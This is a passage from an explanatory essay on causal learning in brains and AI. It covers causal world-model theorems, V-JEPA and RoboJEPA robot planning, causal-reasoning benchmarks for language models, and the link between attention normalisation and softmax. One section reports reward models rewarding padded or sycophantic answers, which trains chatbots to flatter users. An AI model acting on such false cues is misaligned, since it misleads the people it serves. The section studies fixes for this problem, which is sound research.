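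It is less clear how far the mammalian cortex works this way. Some neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond when the mouse is running through a virtual scene and the scene suddenly stops. Many researchers take this response as a sign that the animal's prediction has failed. According to *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits in the visual cortex*, the response depends on the mouse's experience of how the scene moves as it runs. But Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, produced similar responses by stopping moving stripes that had never been linked to the mouse's running. The responses were stronger while the mouse ran, but a cell that combines ordinary signals about vision and movement could show the same increase without making any prediction.

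### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof is not specific to brains.

The barometer can illustrate how the proof works. Suppose a fisherman gains as much from a calm trip as a stormy one would cost, and so should sail whenever a storm is less likely than not. The fisherman can't see the sky or the barometer, but hears about every intervention. Now let someone force a storm with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of a storm is $p$, the total chance is $q + (1-q)p$, and the fisherman should stay ashore once it passes one half. An observer who sees the fisherman switch at $q = 0.286$ can work backwards:

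$$p = \frac{0.5 - q}{1 - q} = 0.30.$$

The observer repeats this with the needle forced down. The fisherman still switches at 0.286, so the needle doesn't affect storms. With the pressure forced low, the fisherman won't sail until someone promises to force calm weather at least half the time, which means the chance of a storm has risen to 1. The observer has learned from the fisherman's choices alone that pressure causes storms and the needle doesn't. Richens and Everitt show that such switching points reveal the whole network of causes behind the outcome, including variables the agent never sees.

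A fisherman who relied on the correlation between needles and storms would fail this test, by staying ashore whenever someone pressed the needle down.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome by changing the environment, just as deciding to sail doesn't change the weather. This assumption excludes most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect to be able to relax it. The theorem also assumes that some change in the environment would alter the best decision, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. Finally, it holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require precise coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies without changing its average.

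The most demanding premise is robustness, which requires the agent to choose well under every *local* intervention on every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes, shifts or otherwise transforms a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who can't experiment on them.

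If an agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, its causal model may be slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links. While the shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Conversely, an agent with an accurate enough causal model can make good decisions under these changes, whatever its goal.

An agent that handles every intervention well must know what interventions do, which may seem obvious. But its decisions about a single outcome also contain a surprising amount of information about everything that leads to that outcome.

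The theorem doesn't imply that today's capable systems have full causal models, because nothing in the real world is robust to every possible change. A high score on familiar problems is not robustness in this sense. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. If the training data can't distinguish one set of causes from another, no agent can learn the difference from it, and none will be robust. The theorem doesn't specify how an agent gets its knowledge, so it doesn't support the claim that the agent has to act to get it. It also assumes part of the grounding, since an agent that hears "someone pressed the needle" has to know what that refers to.

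Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Here a world model is a set of probabilities for what happens next, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent must be able to achieve many goals, some of which require a sequence of up to $n$ steps. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far its chance of success may fall below the best possible, as a fraction of it. If the true probability of some result is $P$ and the agent's choices imply $\hat{P}$, then

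$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$ and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps and at most 0.07 if it can handle 101. The proof again relies on giving the agent a choice, this time between two incompatible goals. The agent's choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve.

An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. It only has to pick the best action, and that choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the environment is finite, has unchanging rules and is fully observable to the agent. Judging by its title, a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

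These world models contain less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem requires. An agent that pursues many goals in one environment has to know what its own actions do. But if two things always change together and the agent can predict both, it may not need to know which causes the other. It would need that knowledge if someone else intervened on one of them. Achieving new goals in a familiar world therefore takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed world.

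### Can a model learn causes from text?

A model trained only on text has never pressed an avocado or held down a needle, but text contains many reports by people who have done such things and explained what happened.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in their training data and repeating it reduced their training error. They call such models "causal parrots". For example, a scientist could infer from measurements on mountains that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can get this fact from a sentence on Wikipedia. This is consistent with the theorem about observational data, because the text already contains the causal assumptions.

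In *Foundation models are not the brain*, Trappenberg argues that the architecture of later models that write out their reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, makes it most likely that their reasons are memorised associations too.

However, where a model got a fact doesn't determine whether it counts as knowledge. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never run an experiment on it. "Parrot" better describes a system that can repeat a causal fact but can't use it in a new case. Zečević and colleagues included tests of this kind, with chains of causes between invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 can't have memorised facts about Quabs. It may have learned the general pattern that if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z, but applying that pattern to new cases is already more than recitation.

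Pearl had argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of seeing. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that passive data need not be observational. If a scientist intervenes and writes up the result, someone who reads the report still learns the result of an intervention.

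They also showed that a network can learn by imitation how to experiment. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used them to make one variable as large as possible. A network learned to predict the expert's actions without taking any itself. In every training system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where E depended strongly on D. It experimented, discovered the link and used it, and its results were close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of simple rules based on correlations or on repeating whatever had worked best.

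Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a puzzle in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture matters. Only two of the three properties ever mattered in the examples. The model could solve new puzzles in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

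This is good evidence that passive training can get beyond correlations, but it has limits. The networks had learned from the expert how to find causes, but when the researchers tested them, they still had to run their own experiments to find the causes in each new system. The systems were also tiny, and the expert's experiments were neat and complete, unlike most of what people write.

Imitation can also mislead a learner when the expert knows something the learner doesn't. Suppose a model learns from the logbooks of captains who could see the sky but didn't record what they saw. These captains usually stayed in port because they saw a storm coming, so in the logbooks staying in port predicts a storm. If the model then decides to stay in port, it may treat its own decision as evidence that a storm is coming. This is the barometer mistake again, and corollary discharges help animals avoid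 mistakes of this kind. Ortega and colleagues concluded that imitation alone can't solve this problem in general. Lampinen and colleagues, who cite that work, expect models that also train by acting to learn better causal strategies.

A text-trained model can have causal knowledge, and the remaining doubt is mostly about grounding. The model connects the word "soft" to avocados through the writing of people who have squeezed them. Harnad would have called the model's meaning parasitic on theirs, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle whether that matters. The connection is much more direct when the model works on a computer. If it deletes a line of a program, runs the program and reads the error message, it has intervened on the thing its words refer to. The same model can therefore be much better grounded in software than in fruit.

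## Training networks to learn causes, and what it has achieved

Engineers have tried three main ways to get causal knowledge into networks. Some look for variables that describe the world and can change one at a time. Some train world models on video and records of actions. Others build agents that run their own experiments.

### Finding variables that change separately

No single pixel in a camera image makes a cup fall, so *causal representation learning* tries to infer the variables behind the pixels, such as the cup's position, and sometimes the causal links between those variables.

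Observation alone can't identify the right variables. Suppose a set of images shows a cup and a bowl whose positions, $z_1$ and $z_2$, vary independently along bell curves of the same width. A network could describe every image equally well with the mixtures

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

because these are also independent and follow the same bell curves. But if someone moves only the cup by one centimetre, $z_1$ changes and $z_2$ doesn't, while $u$ and $v$ both change by 0.71. A learner that sees images from before and after many such moves can search for the description in which each move changes the fewest variables. It can then look for causal links by checking which other variables respond later.

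*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) cites a 2020 proof that separating the variables is impossible without extra assumptions about both the model and the data. It also lists data that can help, including sequences over time with occasional interventions, and small changes that affect only a few variables, such as those caused by an agent's actions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) adds to these pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention, even if the data doesn't specify what the intervention was. Training still doesn't identify which variable represents the cup, and that variable may measure the cup's position on a stretched scale.

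There is little evidence yet that training networks to learn causes makes AI systems more capable. To check what a network has learned, researchers need to know the true causal variables, and real photographs aren't labelled with them. According to *CausalVerse* (2025), earlier evaluations therefore relied on very simple artificial data or on indirect measures, such as performance on a later task. *CausalVerse* offers realistic simulated scenes with known causes. In *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026), the learner itself acts on the scene, but the paper's demonstrations don't establish that the method recovers the right causal links in general.

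This line of work comes from statistics and Pearl's theory of causation, not from the study of brains, though it resembles how children pull two beads apart to test them separately.

### A world model that plans with a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) starts from theories of the brain in which people learn an internal model of the world, use it to predict what they will sense, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Their AI model, built at Meta, is trained in two stages.

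In the first stage, it learns from more than a million hours of internet video. Software hides parts of each clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, called features, and a predictor guesses the features of the hidden parts. The loss is

$$L = \big\|P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\big\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the clip with parts missing, $y$ the whole clip, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $\bar{E}$ a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The slow copy helps to prevent a cheap solution in which the encoder gives every clip the same features and the predictor is always right.

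Assran and colleagues point out that these predictions don't directly account for what an agent's actions would cause. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. The predictor learns to produce the features of the next frame from the current features and an action. An action is the change in the position and angle of the arm's hand and in how far its gripper is open.

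To use the model, someone gives it a photograph of the goal. The planner samples hundreds of actions, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph's features. It then samples new actions similar to those and repeats the process several times. The arm makes one move, and the planner starts over from the new camera image.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions. Each figure is the average success rate over both labs, with ten attempts in each.

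| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is impressive transfer to new surroundings, but Octo is not a matched control. It was trained on over a million robot recordings, while the world model was trained on 23,000 of them and a vast amount of ordinary video. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, and they supplied photographs of intermediate steps for the last two tasks. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from predicting the effects of actions.

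The comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video, is better matched, because both models were trained further on the same robot data and planned with the same kind of search. Cosmos failed every time at picking up and placing an object. It took four minutes to choose an action using 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds using 800, so speed may explain much of V-JEPA 2's advantage. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis that attributes the success of such planners to combining action data with the prediction of features instead of pixels.

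V-JEPA 2 never chose an action during training. It was like Held and Hein's passenger kitten, except that it also had a record of the other agent's actions. It could still plan in new labs, which supports Lampinen and colleagues' point that a learner can get causal knowledge from other agents' interventions.

### Larger world models

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the first stage so that the model also predicts features for the visible parts of a clip. As a result, the model represents where things are more precisely, and the paper reports a 20% improvement in grasping success on a real robot arm.

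Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and enlarged the part that predicts the effects of actions to as many as 8 billion weights. They trained it on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. On scenes the models had not seen, the prediction error followed

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma\ln C},$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, $E$ the error that more computation can't remove, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the error of those with 4 billion and 8 billion.

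One of their tests in simulated kitchens comes close to testing causal knowledge directly. The arm has to push an object to a new place and then return to where it started. The start and goal images differ only in the object's position, so a planner that only moves the arm to its position in the goal image will do nothing. No model succeeded with fewer than about $10^{22}$ operations of training, about 100 times as many as were needed for moving the arm to a target.

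On a real arm, given one photograph of the desired final state, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up and placing. π0.5, which follows written instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues warn that the two models are not directly comparable, because they receive different kinds of goal and were trained differently. The researchers suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. The 27% does not show a decline from V-JEPA 2's 80%, because that earlier model also had photographs of the intermediate steps.

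*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that these models are usually trained to predict single frames, which can't contain velocity, since one photograph of a ball doesn't show which way it is rolling. Velocity matters because the same push affects a ball at rest and a moving ball differently. The paper proposes separating position from motion in the model's features, which also improved planning.

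Other developers build models that generate whole scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) produces images, video and three-dimensional spaces, including what a camera would see from a new position. Predicting that view is different from predicting what happens when someone knocks over a cup, because moving a camera is an action that mostly reveals a scene rather than changing it.

### Agents that run experiments

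An agent can also choose its own interventions. It keeps several hypotheses about what causes what, runs an experiment for which they predict different results, and becomes more confident in the hypotheses that predicted the outcome better.

The barometer shows why this works. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the needle causes storms and that air pressure causes both the storms and the needle's movement. Watching the needle would leave the odds even, even after ten years. If the agent instead forces the needle down, the chance of a storm is 79% under the first hypothesis and 30% under the second. Each calm day then multiplies the odds in favour of air pressure by 0.70/0.21, or about 3.3, and each storm divides them by about 2.6. After ten days with three storms, the odds are about 250 to 1 in favour of air pressure.

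*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose explicit mechanisms for a system and a statistical method to choose experiments that distinguish between them. The paper notes that good predictions on a limited set of tests don't establish that a mechanism is the true one.

Language models can also carry out the whole process of causal discovery themselves. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on systems with randomly generated causal relationships, so the agents could not rely on remembered facts. The agents identified these relationships more accurately when they combined observation with intervention than when they only intervened. A common weakness was stopping too early.

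*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. A production system, such as a greenhouse, has started to perform badly, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls. Their names are realistic, but the researchers assigned their effects at random to make knowledge from books unreliable. An agent passes if its fix achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and its causal explanation is mostly right.

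GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with public weights stayed below 4%. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in 89% of cases but found a working fix in only half, usually because the dose was wrong or a second control was missing. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes.

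A simple script fixed about 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested the most promising ones. It was poor at explaining the cause, though, and so were many of the agents. Across all the models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

These agents draw little on neuroscience. Their closest link to the study of minds is the blicket detector, a psychology test in which people work out which objects set off a machine. Researchers have adapted it for language models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the models readily infer that any one of several objects can set off the machine, but fail when two objects are needed together. Adults have the same bias, while young children explore more openly.

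### Have models trained mainly on text caught up?

High scores on causal questions are weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they appear. CLADDER, a widely used test, generates yes-or-no questions from a causal diagram and a set of probabilities, and leading models now often score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% using only superficial features of the questions. Many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

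Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background and the causal diagram from CLADDER's questions, which should make many of them impossible to answer properly. The accuracy of five leading models fell by no more than 4.2 percentage points. In one question, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" reliably reversed the answer of an older model, GPT-5.2. They conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of it in their training data.

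That is plausible, but a model could also infer a missing diagram from familiar variable names, or default to the simplest one. Their other main result, on a similar test with abstract names called CounterBench, is harder to interpret. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%. A classifier that can't reason about causes should not do so well on a good test of causal reasoning, so CounterBench probably has superficial patterns too.

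Tests in which the model gathers its own evidence are more informative. On the ACED questions that state which effect to measure, nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% correctly in their best set-up, but agents struggled when they had to decide what to measure. Open-ended questions about what would follow if the world were different also remain hard. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), with 64.6 out of 100.

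Models trained mainly on text have therefore nearly closed the gap on tasks where someone else poses the causal question, but not on tasks where they must find the question themselves. A lack of grounding probably doesn't explain the rest, since the script in ACED had no body or senses and nearly matched the best agent. Chen and colleagues had also limited each agent to its latest result, its own notes and stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. Much of the difficulty seems to come from poor planning and record-keeping.

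None of these tests requires a model to lift or otherwise handle objects. The world models that can do so with a robot arm still learned from recorded actions, less than 62 hours of them for V-JEPA 2 and thousands of hours for RoboJEPA. Comparing finished commercial models also can't isolate the effect of acting, because they differ in size, data and training. A better test would give two copies of one model the same amount of further training, one on records of interventions and the other on ordinary text.

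### Rao's proposal

Rao and colleagues want to go further and rebuild foundation models (large models trained on broad data) around actions, compositional structure and episodic memory.

A language model that acts usually uses one network both to predict text and to choose what to do. The proposed design instead uses a world model to predict the next state and a separate policy network to choose the action. The policy network sends the world model a copy of each command, much like a corollary discharge, so the system can compare the predicted result with the actual one.

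Both networks have several levels, which run at different speeds. "Go to the grocery store" might be an action at the top level. This action sets up a lower-level network for walking to the door. When the system reaches the door or gets stuck, the lower-level network returns control to the top level, which sets up the next step. Many errands involve walking to the door, so the system can reuse that network.

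The top level is a memory where the system stores important events, perhaps those it predicted badly. During an offline "sleep" phase, the system would replay new combinations of these events to keep its knowledge up to date. An existing language model could be part of this system, or stay outside it and receive summaries.

Rao and colleagues argue that such a system would hallucinate less, use less energy, and be safer and easier to interpret. Their perspective article includes no new experiments. Small networks based on the same theory of the cortex have learned to examine images a piece at a time, divide objects into parts and plan routes through buildings. These demonstrations are useful, but they don't test the claims about safety and hallucination at the scale of a foundation model. A grounded model might reject the idea of a cup floating in the air, but it's hard to see how experience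 of handling objects would stop it from inventing a court case.

RoboJEPA partly tests these three additions, although Zholus and colleagues didn't design it to. It separates the world model from the choice of actions, as Rao and colleagues recommend. But its predictor treats all its input as one flat sequence, looks back at most eight time steps, and has no store of past events. It still transferred to new scenes, so hierarchy and memory are not necessary for that. Its weakest results were on the task with the most stages, where they might help.

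### Imitators that copy the wrong thing

A network that learns to drive by imitating people can drive worse when it is given more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, made this problem well known. Suppose the network learns from recordings that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, but it is an effect of braking. A network that relies on it will keep braking once the light is on but will never start braking.

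Ordinary measures of accuracy can hide the failure. If the driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute for two seconds, the decision changes only twice in 600. An imitator that always repeats the last action would match the driver 99.7% of the time, but it would fail to brake for the first pedestrian in its path. More recordings of the same kind would not help. If the engineers covered the light, the network would have to learn when to brake from the road.

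Here the learner sees everything but doesn't know which parts the expert was responding to, unlike in the problem with the captains' logbooks, where the expert had seen something the learner could not. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes de Haan and colleagues' remedy. The remedy first separates the input into distinct variables, then trains a policy that can work with any subset of them as the assumed causes, and finally tests different subsets in the environment to see which works. With 20 variables, there are about a million subsets. De Haan and colleagues had tested the remedy only in simplified settings.

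Later remedies often use extra information from people. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a human demonstrator looked, which helps an imitator ignore what the demonstrator ignored. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls causal confusion "a standing hazard" of imitation, because no specialised fix for one form of it has been shown to work on another. The general remedy is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the imitator gets into, which takes much of the expert's time. This helps even if, as some researchers argue, imitators fail because their own mistakes lead them into situations missing from the recordings, rather than because of causal confusion.

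### Reward models that prize the wrong thing

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If people tend to choose longer answers because those are more complete, the reward model may learn to give answers higher scores just for being longer, which trains the chatbot to pad its answers.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study by Tien and colleagues that found this kind of confusion in three robot tasks. It occurred even with large numbers of human preferences, and with every collection method the researchers tried. In language models, the best-known false cues are length and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth.

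*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to remove such cues by changing the training data. A language model first lists the qualities that should make an answer good, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to answers with bullet points, these ties train it to give bullet points no credit when the content is irrelevant.

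*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the reward model so that it separates the features that should determine the score from those that only tend to accompany good answers. This model's scores depended substantially less than those of strong alternatives on length in mathematical answers and on sycophancy in conversation.

This is a real but limited gain for alignment. The researchers knew which false cues to look for, and a reward model could still rely on one that nobody has thought of. The rubric method also depends on a language model to identify what makes an answer good. If that model is biased toward flattery, it may list flattery among the causes of a good answer.

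### Are causally trained networks easier to read?

Networks that learn causes should, in principle, be easier to understand. If a network had one variable for each real cause, an engineer could read its state as a list of facts about the world. *Incorporating Interventional Independence* repeats this claim but doesn't test whether people find such networks easier to understand.

The largest world models are still hard to interpret. RoboJEPA's predictions are thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, so Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn them into video. That network also fills in the frames between predictions, so a viewer can't be sure whether a detail comes from the world model or the video network. *Model Discovery Agent* is easier to read because its language model has to write out the causal mechanisms explicitly, but the language model itself is as opaque as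 before.

Interpretability researchers also use the word "causal" to describe what produces a network's output, which they study by disabling neurons or using attribution patching. These methods could work equally well on a network that has wrongly learned that barometer needles cause storms, and might identify the exact neurons responsible for the error. Even if a network understood storms perfectly, researchers might be unable to work out how it does so.

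## Selective attention in brains and attention layers in transformers

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian first has to pick the pedestrian out from parked cars, shop signs and reflections. This is selective attention, which can be necessary because capacity is limited or because the task itself requires it. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention in general as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". But researchers have used the word for so many things that one group titled an article "No one knows what attention is".

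Arousal is a general level of alertness. Coffee might make the driver quicker to notice everything, whereas selective attention helps the driver notice the pedestrian over the shop signs. Working memory holds information for a short time, such as the name of the street the driver is looking for. It often guides attention but sometimes misdirects it. In experiments Lindsay describes, people searched for one object while remembering another, and seeing the remembered object interfered with the search.

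Awareness is harder to separate from attention, since people are mostly aware of what they attend to. In *Attention*, Grossberg (2021) argues that paying attention can't be separated from seeing, hearing, knowing or feeling, and explains attention and consciousness with the same brain circuits. However, information can affect the brain without reaching awareness. In an experiment Lindsay describes, people looked for letters while dots drifted in the background, too faintly for anyone to notice their direction. The people later became better at judging the direction that had accompanied the target letters. A definition of attention as favouring some signals over others doesn't require awareness, so it can apply to software without implying that the software is conscious.

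### Goals and distractions

Someone looking for a friend in a red coat favours red things. This goal-driven attention is called *top-down*. Attention can also be *bottom-up*, or captured by a stimulus, as when a sudden flash draws the person's eyes whatever they are looking for.

Visual search depends on both the stimulus and the searcher's goal. A single odd item among identical ones seems to pop out, and adding more of the identical items hardly slows people down. When the target resembles the other items, each extra item typically adds about 50 milliseconds, according to *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995). After a little practice, a digit can pop out from a crowd of letters because the person is looking for it, even though it is no brighter or larger than they are.

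A person's own name, spoken across a noisy room, draws their attention away from their current goal because of what it means to them, not because it is loud, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Some capture of this kind is useful, since a driver looking at a shop sign would be dangerous if nothing could distract them from it.

### Objects compete for neurons

In a typical experiment that Desimone and Duncan describe, people glimpse a few letters and report only the black ones. They are much less likely to report a black N when two other black letters appear with it, but extra white letters make little difference. People can therefore process only a few objects at once, and can keep unwanted ones from using up that capacity. Interference between two objects disappears if they appear about a second apart, even though people still have to remember both, so the main limit seems to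 be on taking objects in rather than storing them.

The structure of the visual system suggests a reason for selective attention. A neuron at the first stage of the visual cortex responds to a patch of the scene about 0.2 degrees wide. A neuron at the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects responds to a patch about 25 degrees wide, which often contains several objects. Its response might mean one red object or two yellow ones.

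In their theory of *biased competition*, Desimone and Duncan propose that objects compete for neurons' responses, and that attention biases this competition. A short-term description of what the person needs, the *attentional template*, gives an advantage to whatever matches it. In this theory, attention is the outcome of many competitions in different parts of the brain, whereas the popular picture of attention as a spotlight requires a separate beam that lights up part of the scene.

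Recordings from monkeys support the idea of competition. When a neuron's patch of the visual field contains two objects, one of which normally excites the neuron more strongly, the neuron responds substantially more strongly if the monkey attends to that object than if it attends to the other. The image reaching the eyes is the same in both cases.

### The normalisation model

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, turned this competition into a formula. In a simplified form, the response to stimulus $i$ is

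$$R_i = \frac{A_iE_i}{\sum_j A_jE_j + \sigma}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the drive, the excitation that the stimulus would cause by itself, and $A_i$ is the gain that attention applies to it. The sum pools the attended drive of all the stimuli, and $\sigma$ is a constant.

Suppose two stimuli each have a drive of 10, with $\sigma = 1$ and no attention to either, so that both gains are 1. Each response is 10/(10 + 10 + 1), or 0.476. If attention doubles the gain on one of them, its response rises to 20/31, or 0.645, and the other's falls to 10/31, or 0.323. Nothing has suppressed the second stimulus directly. It loses because the total that divides its drive has grown. (Reynolds and Heeger take a weighted average over neighbouring neurons where this example takes a sum, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.)

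The model's main achievement is to explain results that seemed to conflict. Many studies had found *gain modulation*, in which attention scales a neuron's response up or down without changing what it responds to. But some found that attention helped mainly with faint stimuli, while others found a sizeable effect with strong ones too. The formula can produce either result, depending on the sizes of the stimulus and the attended area. For one small stimulus with nothing else in the pool, doubling the gain raises the response by 83% if the drive is 0.1 but by only 5% if it is 10. A large stimulus also excites many neighbouring neurons. If attention covers only its centre, the neighbours' drive stays in the pool without the boost, like the second stimulus's drive in the example. Attention then still raises a strong response by about a third.

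The two main experiments did use stimuli of different sizes, but neither controlled how widely the monkeys spread their attention, and Reynolds and Heeger chose the model's settings to make its curves resemble the data. In the same year, *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* (Lee and Maunsell, 2009) reported that a similar model accounted well for recordings from individual neurons. Few other studies made such a direct test, according to *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*. Researchers have since extended the model, for example to hearing in *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields*.

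### Inside an attention layer

Consider a language model reading "The kettle boiled, so Maya moved it". To process "it", the model needs information from earlier in the sentence, and an attention layer supplies it in four steps:

1. The layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices to get its query (what it needs), key (what others can match) and value (what it passes on).
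2. It compares the query of "it" with the key of every token up to that point. Each comparison multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key. The result is a score, $s_i$.
3. The exponential formula that routers use, called *softmax*, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

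4. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose only "kettle" and "Maya" matter and their scores are equal, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising the score for "kettle" by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, doubles its exponential, so the weights become 0.667 and 0.333. If the value of "kettle" is (6, 0) and that of "Maya" is (0, 6), the output moves from (3, 3) to (4, 2). The model then adds this output to its existing vector for "it". The model learns to connect "it" with "kettle" through backpropagation, which adjusts the three matrices until the layer's outputs help to predict text.

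### The same division, without the constant

Softmax also divides by a pooled total. If $e^{s_i}$ replaces the attended drive $A_iE_i$, the two formulas differ only by $\sigma$. Adding $\ln 2$ to a score has the same effect on the attended drive as doubling the gain.

| Attended drives | Responses with a constant of 1 | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.476 and 0.476 | 0.500 and 0.500 |
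| 20 and 10 | 0.645 and 0.323 | 0.667 and 0.333 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.083 and 0.083 | 0.500 and 0.500 |

In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2025) describe softmax attention as a special case of the brain's normalisation.

The constant matters mainly when the drives are small. In the model of the brain, two faint stimuli produce two faint responses. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so two equally poor matches still get half the weight each. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out, an attention layer can't lower all its weights at once, even when no token is very relevant.

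Trained models often deal with this by putting the unwanted weight on a token where it does little harm, usually the first. Researchers call this token an *attention sink*. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink has to form in a task where the model must respond only when a trigger appears. In the paper's experiment, a small model put nearly all its weight on the first position whenever there was no trigger. A version whose weights didn't have to add up to 1 was about as accurate and formed no sink.

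Some developers have in effect restored the constant. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the model card for two of its open models, each attention pattern has a learned number in the softmax denominator, which lets it attend to no token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports the same change in another model, MiMo-V2-Flash. This addition gives the formula the same form as the normalisation model. OpenAI's description compares the change with earlier work on transformers, not with the visual cortex, so engineers seem to have reached a brain-like solution while solving a problem of their own.

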